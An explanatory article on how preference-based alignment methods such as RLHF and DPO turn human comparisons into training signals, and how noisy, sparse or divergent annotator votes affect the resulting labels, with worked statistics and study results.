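# How Preference-Based Alignment Responds to Noisy Estimates of Human Preference

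## How human choices between two responses become a training signal

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write responses like it. The prompt, the two responses and the recorded pick make up a preference pair, in which the preferred response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Developers rely on these pairs for qualities like tone, tact and usefulness, which nobody can state as a rule for a program to check. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

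The choice between two responses usually comes from one annotator or a handful. Other people might have chosen differently, so the label is a noisy estimate of what a wider population prefers. How much harm the noise does depends on how the label is then used.

### Where preference training comes in

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of writing. The resulting model is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that, given one quiz question, such a model is likely to continue with another, because quiz questions often come in lists in its training text. All training after pretraining is called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three types: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, where it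 learns from pairs of responses; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests.

Preference training dominated post-training in early 2023, but Lambert now calls its original form "just one piece of post-training", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names verifiable rewards as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. Preference training's remaining role is to improve open-ended quality. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues run it as the last of eight stages, where it raised their model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Some of the preference pairs no longer involve human votes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in the training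 of the open model Olmo 3 that mark a large model's answer as chosen and a much smaller model's as rejected.

### One pair, from prompt to label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) details the classic procedure with human annotators, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning writes several responses, which differ because it draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Suppose response A lists small changes to the working week, response B recommends finding a mentor and planning a move, and a contractor who reads both prefers A. The dataset gains one row containing the prompt, A as the chosen response, and B as the rejected one. The row does not record how strongly the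 contractor preferred A.

The roughly 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking gave a preference for every pair of responses in it, which makes six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to limit cost. Where Ouyang and colleagues could measure agreement, their training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, a second labeller would have preferred the other response in more than a quarter of comparisons.

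### From labels to scores

A row about A and B is of no direct use for responses that nobody has compared. To generalise, developers assume that every response has a numerical score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of each being picked. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

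Here x is the prompt, the two y's are the responses, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response an even chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to modern deep learning, compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Only differences count, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The assumption is strong because it gives each response a single score that holds for everybody and treats any variation between annotators as chance.

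A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and fit it with a final layer that outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next token. They then train it to minimise, on average over all pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with w for the chosen (winning) response and l for the rejected (losing) one. The loss approaches zero as the chosen response pulls ahead and grows steadily as it falls behind, so each training step widens the lead of whichever response the label favours. In a test where Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tried them on another, the models predicted 72.4% of picks within the training groups and 69.6% in the group left out. The higher figure is almost exactly the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves, so the reward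 model predicted a labeller's pick about as well as a colleague would have.

### Chasing the score on a leash

With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model itself by reinforcement learning. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure, from human picks to reward model to reinforcement learning, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective has two parts:

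$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

π is the language model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The reference model, marked by the subscript "ref", is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

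The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model could learn to produce text that the reward model scores too highly, or to repeat a single high-scoring answer. Human labels are not used directly at this stage, so any errors in them affect the language model through the reward model's scores.

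### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that a developer can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), begins from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution for any given score:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

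In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and divide by Z(x) so that the results sum to one. The proof rewrites the objective, up to constants, as the divergence between π and this distribution, which reaches its minimum only when the two coincide. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

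This looks useless at first, since Z(x) is a sum over every response anyone could write. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so the term cancels. Substituting the model in training for the ideal one leaves

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta h, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

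and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

The log-ratio margin, h, is how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does, measured in log-odds. The two models are identical at the start of training, so h is zero.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends on the assumption that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that when they do not, DPO and RLHF may produce very different language models from the same data.

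### A single loss value

In an invented example for the career prompt, the reference model gives response A a log-probability of −42 and response B one of −40, so it slightly favours B. (Values this low are normal because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.) After some training on pairs in which A beat B, the model gives A −39 and B −42. A's log-probability minus B's has risen from −2 to 3, so h is 5. With β = 0.1, βh is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622, or 0.474. Before training, h was 0 and the loss was −log 0.5, or 0.693.

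The slope of this curve determines the weight update. Each step raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, both with strength β·σ(−βh). In the example, that strength has fallen from 0.050 at the start to 0.038 because the model already orders the pair as the label does. If the annotator had picked B instead, the same model would have h = −5, a loss of 0.974 and a strength of 0.062. DPO therefore gives more weight to labels that contradict the model's current ordering than to labels that confirm it, and it cannot distinguish a correction from a mistake.

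### What β does

In RLHF, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO has no separate penalty, but β plays the same role by setting how large a margin h the model needs to express a given difference in score. Since the score difference equals βh, a difference of 1 requires h = 10 at β = 0.1, which means training multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 22,000. At β = 0.5 it requires only h = 2, and the odds are multiplied by about 7. Even the larger factor can build up from small changes spread over hundreds of tokens. Still, a lower β lets the pairs move the model further from where it began.

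Pan and colleagues reach a similar result without the Bradley-Terry model by making the simplifying assumption that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws. Minimising the DPO loss then multiplies each response's reference probability by (c/r)^(1/β), where c is the response's frequency among chosen responses and r is its frequency among rejected ones. If a response appears twice as often among the chosen as among the rejected, its reference probability is multiplied by 4 at β = 0.5 and by 1,024 at β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

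### Win rate as the yardstick

Researchers mostly judge the outcome by win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline model's. When the baseline is the model before preference training, a win rate of 50% means that the training brought no improvement by this measure. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a reward model that the experimenters treat as the truth. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses a "gold" reward model as the judge and counts a win whenever that model scores the trained model's response higher, by any margin.

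A win rate therefore depends on its judge. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time under one set of instructions and 54% under another that added concision as a criterion. The human judges agreed with each other on only 65% of these comparisons. A gap of a few points between two methods is weak evidence of a difference unless the same judge, with the same instructions, produced both numbers.

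### Where the vote count drops out

Suppose that five annotators had compared responses A and B, and A had won by three votes to two. The usual DPO dataset would contain the same row as if A had won five to nothing, and the loss in the example would be 0.474 in both cases. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published takes the positions of the preferred and dispreferred responses as input and has no argument for a vote count. Standard reward-model training also uses only the winner. The reinforcement learning that follows uses only the reward model's scores, so it cannot recover the vote split. Much of the InstructGPT data had only one vote per comparison, so there was no split to record.

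The mathematics does not demand this. Christiano and colleagues, who were training simulated robots and Atari players from short video clips, stored each judgment as a pair of weights on the two options. A clear pick put all the weight on one clip and a tie put half on each, while clips that the annotator could not compare stayed out of the data. Their loss used both weights:

$$-\,\mu_1 \log P(y_1 \succ y_2) \;-\; \mu_2 \log P(y_2 \succ y_1)$$

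The loss could represent a three-to-two vote with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They also assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes when one option is clearly better. The standard losses for language models keep only the term for the preferred response and don't account for such mistakes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a careful annotator's label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, an assumption they say most reward-model training makes implicitly. A given pair usually gets only one or a few draws, and training treats the result as the correct answer even though it is a small sample of opinion. The random variation in these draws might average out over very many pairs.

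## What a few annotators reveal about a population's preference

Random errors in labels offset each other only when the labels are averaged, as in a win rate that pools thousands of votes. A training row that marks the less popular response as chosen keeps that label however large the dataset is. In both cases, the damage depends on how far a handful of votes can stray from the population's preference on a single pair, and elementary statistics gives the size of that error.

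### The vote share as an estimate

The population preference, p*, is the probability that a randomly drawn member of the target population prefers the first response of a pair. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, write it as an average over annotators. Each annotator h has a personal probability p_h of picking the first response, and

$$p^* = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,[\,p_h\,]$$

An annotator with a settled view has a p_h of 0 or 1. If everyone's view is settled, p* is the fraction of people who prefer the first response, so p* = 0.6 means that 60% of them prefer it. But p* = 0.6 could also mean that everyone wavers and picks the first response 60% of the time. Collecting one vote per person isn't enough to distinguish these two populations.

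A developer can observe the vote share among m annotators, but nobody observes p* directly. The vote share is the mean of the annotators' votes, where a vote for the first response counts as 1 and a vote for the second counts as 0.

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = p^*, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat{p}] = \frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{m}$$

The middle equation shows that the vote share is an unbiased estimate of the population preference p*. A random annotator's vote equals 1 with probability p*, so its expected value is p*, and averaging several votes does not change that. The third equation gives the spread of the vote share. A single 0-or-1 vote has variance p*(1 − p*), and the mean of m independent votes has variance p*(1 − p*)/m. The square root of that variance is the typical size of the sampling error, the gap between the vote share and p*. Halving the typical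 error takes four times as many annotators.

The proof assumes independent draws from a fixed population. Asking one person five times does not give five independent draws, since someone with a settled view votes the same way each time. Annotators who confer, or who follow the same quirk in the instructions, also provide less information than the same number of independent annotators. If any two of the m votes on a pair have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is 1.8 for nine annotators at ρ = 0.1. The population also isn't fixed if a contractor replaces its staff halfway through a project.

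Careless annotators cause a different kind of error, which pulls the expected vote share toward 0.5. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, an annotator judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the others. If a fifth of all votes are coin flips, the expected vote share is 0.82 for a pair with p* = 0.9 and 0.58 for a pair with p* = 0.6. Hiring more annotators of the same kind narrows the spread around 0.82 but doesn't move the expected share closer to 0.9.

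### How often a majority picks the less popular response

Take a pair with p* = 0.6, where six people in ten prefer response A and four prefer response B. With three annotators, B wins if all three pick it (0.4³ = 0.064) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288), for a total of 35%. The same calculation for other panels, and for a pair with p* = 0.9, gives:

| Annotators | Typical error of the vote share (p* = 0.6) | Majority picks B (p* = 0.6) | Majority picks B (p* = 0.9) |
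|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 28 points | 35% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 22 points | 32% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 16 points | 27% | 0.09% |

Using three annotators instead of one triples the cost. It removes almost three quarters of the errors on the lopsided pair but only about an eighth on the close pair, so extra votes help most where a single vote was already likely to be right.

A unanimous vote is weaker evidence of the population's preference than it looks. At p* = 0.6, three annotators are unanimous 28% of the time (0.216 for A plus 0.064 for B), and about 23% of those unanimous votes are for B. At p* = 0.9, they are unanimous 73% of the time and almost never for B. A developer who sees a three-to-nothing vote can't tell from the vote alone whether the pair has a p* of 0.6 or 0.9.

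*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, a theoretical paper on training classifiers from crowd labels, shows how fast the required panel grows. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) bounds the chance of a wrong majority by

$$2\,e^{-m(1-2q)^2/2}$$

where q is the average chance that one worker gives the wrong label. To push this bound below 5% takes 12 workers at q = 0.1 and 185 at q = 0.4. The bound is loose (an exact count for q = 0.4 comes to about 65), but the pattern is right: the number of votes grows with the inverse square of the distance from an even split.

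Real datasets mix close and lopsided pairs in unknown proportions, though agreement rates give some idea of the mix. Two random annotators agree on a pair with probability p*² + (1 − p*)², and the InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. This rate suggests that between 16% and 27% of single labels go against the majority of the labelling workforce. The lower figure assumes that every pair has the same p*, which would be 0.84, and the higher figure assumes that the data consist of near-ties and pairs on which everyone agrees.

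### Hundreds of votes for a close preference

Naming the winner is easier than measuring by how much it wins. To place p* = 0.6 within five points at 95% confidence, a developer needs

$$m \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 370$$

annotators for that one pair. A three-to-two vote is consistent with nearly any population preference except the most extreme.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a single-author preprint, applies this arithmetic to contests between two models. Here p is the chance that a random evaluator prefers model B's response, averaged over prompts as well as people, and the margin δ is the distance of p from one half. A test at the usual 5% significance level that should detect a real difference nine times in ten takes about

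$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

judgments, leaving ties out. A model that wins 60% of the time needs 263 judgments to show that it is better at all, and one that wins 55% needs about 1,050.

Lee then looked at the margins in two public collections of human votes. Chatbot Arena takes its prompts from users, and MT-Bench has a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Arena votes, six had a margin of 0.1 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which requires 506 votes. Three of 15 MT-Bench pairs also had margins of 0.1 or less, with a median of 0.037, which requires 1,878 votes. The share of near-ties was similar for text-to-image preferences (14.2%) and much larger for code generation (41%).

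The median margin for the Arena pairs was 0.32, large enough for 26 votes to identify the preferred response, which doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that most comparisons have small margins. Lee attributes the size of the Arena margins to selection, since comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. MT-Bench's margins were smaller than Arena's at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles, which casts doubt on the claim that curated benchmarks produce larger margins. The formula is standard and doesn't depend on either claim.

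Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate δ, the winning model's margin above 50%, before committing to a full study. In the worked example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the estimated δ is 0.06 and the full study needs 731 votes. But with only 50 votes, the estimate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the true δ could be 0.20, which would require only 66 votes, or it could be zero. A pilot of this size can reveal a large margin, but it can't measure a small one precisely.

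### Reliability by number of raters

Some annotators score each response on a scale instead of picking a winner. Researchers often report the intraclass correlation for these scores, which is the share of their variation that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or chance. It is 1 when all raters agree on the score of every response, and by a common convention 0.5 counts as moderate and 0.75 as good.

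Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, used this measure to compare written and spoken responses. They drew 100 prompts with two responses each from PRISM, a public set of conversations between people and language models, and recruited 106 people in the United States. The 94 who passed an attention check each rated the responses to 20 prompts, using a slider that ran from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number. Half of the recruits read the responses and half heard them in a synthetic voice, so each response received about nine ratings in each format.

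A single rater's reliability was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, both poor. The reliability of an average over k raters follows from the single-rater figure R₁ by the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,R_1}{1 + (k-1)\,R_1}$$

The reliability of the average rating passes 0.5 with three raters for audio and four for text. With about nine raters, the study's averages reached 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, the latter just short of good. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, solves the same formula for a target of 0.75, which gives k = 3(1 − R₁)/R₁, rounded up, where R₁ is the reliability of a single rater. For text, R₁ is 0.24, so ten raters are needed. The 95% interval for R₁ runs from 0.17 to 0.30, so the true requirement could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

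Reliable average ratings don't guarantee reliable preference labels. The intraclass correlation covers all 200 responses, including bad answers to one prompt and excellent answers to another, while a preference label depends on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which may be tiny. The text and audio panels, with nine raters each, preferred the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of the disagreement reflects the format, because a statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when it let the effect of format vary from prompt to prompt. Sampling error on close pairs must also account for some of it, and agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only prompts with a clear gap in ratings.

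They also used language models to rate the same responses, then checked how often one human rating picked the same winner as the full panel. It did so on 76–78% of the prompts where the models' ratings of the two responses differed most, and on 49–52% of those where they differed least. The models' ratings can therefore predict in advance, at least roughly, which prompts will have the least reliable single labels.

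### Whose preference is p*?

The calculations so far take the population as given, but developers have to choose it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test the model on labels that represent those users. They retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television shows by type of violence and pushed so hard for agreement among their coders that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would share that judgment. More votes from coders like these would give a more precise estimate of the coders' preference, not the viewers'.

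*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how much the choice of annotators changes preference labels. Its main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. Jha promises to release the code once a venue accepts the paper.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. When a pool of two disagrees, it has no majority, so the result depends on a tie-breaking rule. Under the rules Jha tried, the share of comparisons on which experts and crowd workers named opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. Jha therefore relies on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other, which need no tie-breaking rule. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these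 (counting a tie against a win as different) and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset of votes on MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound, arguing that unanimous items are the easier ones. But it could well overstate the difference between experts and crowd workers, because sampling error produces reversals even between two pools from the same population. Suppose everyone came from one population with p* = 0.82 on every pair, and nobody could declare a tie. A pool of two random annotators would be unanimous for A with probability 0.67 and for B with probability 0.03. Among the items where two such pools were each unanimous, about 9% would have opposite winners. Jha doesn't compare expert pools with each other, or crowd pools with each other, which would help separate sampling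 error from a real difference between the groups.

The paper has other evidence that the pools do differ. Jha had three open-weight language models judge a sample of MultiPref, and all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If both pools came from one population, a judge should agree equally with each, apart from chance. The reason for the gap is unknown. Jha first attributed it to noise in the judges' answers, then withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judge showed the smallest gap.

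### Why a ranking can survive thousands of doubtful labels

Despite the reversals, the six models ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels in both datasets. This is possible because a model's win rate is an average, so reversals in opposite directions can offset each other. If a model appears in 1,000 comparisons and a change of annotators turns 50 losses into wins and 42 wins into losses, its win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points. But a training set built from those comparisons would contain all 92 reversed labels, and each would push the language model toward the opposite response.

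The errors cancel only if they are largely unrelated to which model wrote the response. If crowd workers favoured long answers more than experts do, for instance, and one model wrote longer answers than the rest, most reversals would favour that model and its win rate would rise. In MultiPref, switching from experts to the crowd changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so shifts of that size could have changed the ranking.

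Jha says as much and estimates how easily the order could have changed. When the analysis redrew the comparisons at random and ranked the models again, at least one model changed place in 28% of the redraws. Jha calculates that this probability would rise to 86% for ten models and 99.97% for twenty, if they were spread evenly over the same range of win rates with the same shifts. Jha supports the extrapolation by noting that the same calculation gives 28% for six evenly spaced models, matching the redraws. But the exact values deserve some caution, because the real models were not evenly spaced. Jha also puts the chance of a swap at 38% for the closest pair alone, which is more than the 28% for the whole table. Still, more models in the same range clearly means smaller gaps and more swaps.

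### Many pairs or many votes

Suppose a developer can afford B votes and could buy either one vote on each of B pairs or several votes on each of fewer pairs. If the goal is to estimate an average over pairs, such as the rate at which people prefer one model to another, a short derivation shows which option is better.

Let p* vary from pair to pair with variance s², and let w be the average of p*(1 − p*), the variance of a single vote on a given pair. With N random pairs and K independent votes on each, so that NK = B, the variance of the overall average is

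$$\frac{s^2}{N} + \frac{w}{NK} = \frac{K s^2 + w}{B}$$

The part that comes from voters, w/B, depends only on the total number of votes. The part that comes from pairs grows with K, because each repeated vote replaces a new pair. One vote per pair is therefore best whenever pairs differ at all.

If half of the pairs have p* = 0.9 and half have p* = 0.3, then s² is 0.09 and w is 0.15. With 10,000 votes in total, the average has a typical error of 0.49 percentage points at one vote per pair and 0.77 at five. Five votes per pair therefore give the same accuracy as 4,000 votes spread over 4,000 pairs.

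New pairs may also cost money. If finding or writing a pair costs as much as c votes, the total cost is N(c + K), and minimising the variance for a fixed total gives

$$K \approx \sqrt{\frac{c\,w}{s^2}}$$

In the example, if a pair costs as much as ten votes, it is best to collect about four votes per pair. A second vote is worthwhile once a pair costs more than 1.2 times as much as a vote. For everyday chat prompts, a language model can generate two more responses for almost nothing, so one vote per pair (K = 1) is best. Repeated votes make more sense when specialists must write the prompts or when suitable prompts run out.

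Experiments elsewhere in machine learning fit this pattern. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with equal budgets and found that rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. For training classifiers, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once if examples are cheap and workers are good enough. *ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabelling helped in a simulation with 500 labelled examples and only 1,500 more available. A method that could request additional labels for the same example beat one that could not, and its advantage grew with the annotators' error rate; above 20% label noise, relabelling appeared vital. None of these results come from preference training, and the two on classifiers assume that every example has a correct label.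 In the closest test on preferences, Li and colleagues trained automated judges and got better results from 50,000 pairs labelled once than from 5,000 pairs labelled ten times each.

Lee considers the related question of whether choosing prompts carefully can yield more information from a fixed number of votes. Lee proves that when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no allocation of votes can improve by more than a constant factor on allocating them in proportion to how common each type is. A preliminary round to find the most informative prompts helps only if a few types account for most of the difference between the models.

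### One vote per pair still takes many people

The derivation assumes that every vote comes from a different annotator. In practice, the same people label hundreds of pairs, and their personal habits affect every label. If annotators differ in how often they favour model A, with a standard deviation of 10 points, then using 40 of them leaves a typical error of 1.6 points in A's win rate (10 divided by √40). Adding annotators reduces this error, but having the same 40 label more pairs does not.

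In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated two models, one that answered like the human raters and one with 30% of those answers altered at random, and counted the ratings needed to tell them apart. One of their datasets contains social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. Detecting the difference in accuracy required 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept each batch and its raters together.

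Lee found no such inflation in the Arena data, but the check accounted only for correlation between votes on the same prompt, and Arena users seldom share a prompt. It could not detect correlation that one person's habits create among their votes on different prompts.

### Uses that need repeated votes

Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, despite the case for single votes, because several of their scores compare a model's answers on each item with the full spread of human answers. A poor estimate of that spread directly distorts the score. On 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, these scores could distinguish the two models with as few as 1,000 ratings in total, at 40 to 100 raters per conversation. But for plain accuracy on the toxicity comments, one rating per comment worked best.

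The same applies to any use that depends on the vote shares of individual pairs. A developer who wants to discard contested pairs, give them less weight or train toward the vote share needs an estimate of p* for each pair, and one vote provides only a 0 or a 1. Checking a reward model or an automated judge against human labels has the same problem. If the reference labels for close pairs are wrong 40% of the time, even a judge that always agrees with the population's preference will appear wrong on 40% of those pairs.

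Repeated votes need not cover the whole dataset. Broukhim and colleagues propose two raters for prompts where language models rate one response much higher than the other, and three for the rest. They estimate that this would save about a third of the cost on the first group. To learn how often annotators disagree, a developer needs several votes per pair on at least a random subset, and has to store each vote with an identifier for the person who cast it. Jha wanted to repeat the comparison of annotator pools on two more public datasets but could not, because PRISM has one participant per conversation and HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores. Individual votes also let a developer investigate whether the people who preferred the rejected response made a mistake or wanted something else from the answer.

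## Why a good rejected response wins with some annotators

A "rejected" label means only that a response lost one comparison. An excellent response can lose to a slightly better one, or to one that suited a particular annotator. The chosen response may also be poor, if the alternative was worse.

Scoring each response separately shows whether a rejected response is good or bad. UltraFeedback is a public collection of model responses that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) sorted UltraFeedback pairs into bands by absolute quality, including "accepted" if both responses scored at least 7 and "rejected" if both scored below 4. Responses with scores of 9 and 8 therefore form an accepted pair, and responses with scores of 3 and 2 form a rejected pair. A preference dataset still stores the 8 as rejected and the 3 as chosen, and the DPO loss does not distinguish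 between the two pairs.

Nath and colleagues report that GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. These are one model's ratings, and people might still prefer one of the responses. Some of the ties would also disappear on a scale finer than whole numbers. Still, if a training set labels a winner in every such pair, many of its labels have almost no evidence to support them.

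### Four pairs with the same label

In each of the following examples, an annotator picks response A, and the dataset records B as rejected.

A user asks for the capital of Australia. Response A is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and response B is "Canberra is Australia's capital". The two are nearly tied, so an annotator's choice between them reveals nothing about quality. *Beyond the Binary* lists paraphrases and prompts with several correct answers as the two settings where users disagree about which output is better. Reward models' scores correlated only weakly with users' preferences in these settings.

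Another user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Response A discusses the considerations in 356 words, and response B answers in 53. Both come from MultiPref, the dataset with four votes per pair. A reader who wants help with the decision may prefer A, while one who wants a quick answer may prefer B, and neither has made an error. Such disagreement can also come from different readings of a prompt. For example, when a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one response described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

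Suppose the user asks for 17 × 24. Response B gives the correct answer, 408, and response A gives 418 after several neat lines of working. An annotator who doesn't check the arithmetic picks A. This is a mistake, because the same annotator would pick B after checking.

Finally, a user asks whether Kanye West is a good role model. Response A declines to take a side, and response B gives a verdict. An annotator who has never thought about how an assistant should handle such questions may pick A when they notice its balance and B when A seems evasive. The responses clearly differ, but the annotator has no settled preference between them. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, reports that one participant in the PRISM dataset scored the same neutral answer to the Kanye question 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another.

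### What it takes to tell them apart

The recorded label is the same in all four examples, so we cannot infer the cause from the label alone. Asking each person twice can distinguish a population with settled views from one that wavers, which is impossible with one vote per person, however many people vote. People with settled views repeat their choice every time, while people who all pick A with probability 0.6 repeat theirs 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

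But people also change their answers after a slip or when the responses are almost equal. Identifying the cause takes several kinds of evidence:

| Cause | Same annotator, asked again | Other annotators | Separate scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Often switches | Split | Close together |
| Different tastes or readings | Repeats the choice | Split | Differ from person to person |
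| Mistake | Switches after a careful look | Mostly pick B | Higher for B |
| No settled preference | Switches with context or wording | May split | Change from one occasion to the next |

These are typical patterns, and causes can combine. For example, annotators are more likely to read carelessly and to waver when two responses to a difficult question are nearly equal.

What counts as a better label depends on why some annotators prefer the rejected response. In the arithmetic example, reversing the label corrects the error. In the necklace example, reversing it only replaces one group's taste with another's, and the useful quantity is the population preference, p*. For the two sentences about Canberra, either label is harmless unless training fits it strongly.

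### How often annotators diverge

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of real disagreements. It uses the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two human-labelled datasets with prompts drawn mostly from real users. The researchers first restored the samples with the most disagreement, which HelpSteer2's original release had left out. MultiPref's annotators compared the responses and marked each preference as slight or significant, or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators per pair scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

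They counted a pair as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. This rule excludes the mildest splits, many of which are probably near-ties. By this definition, preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2.

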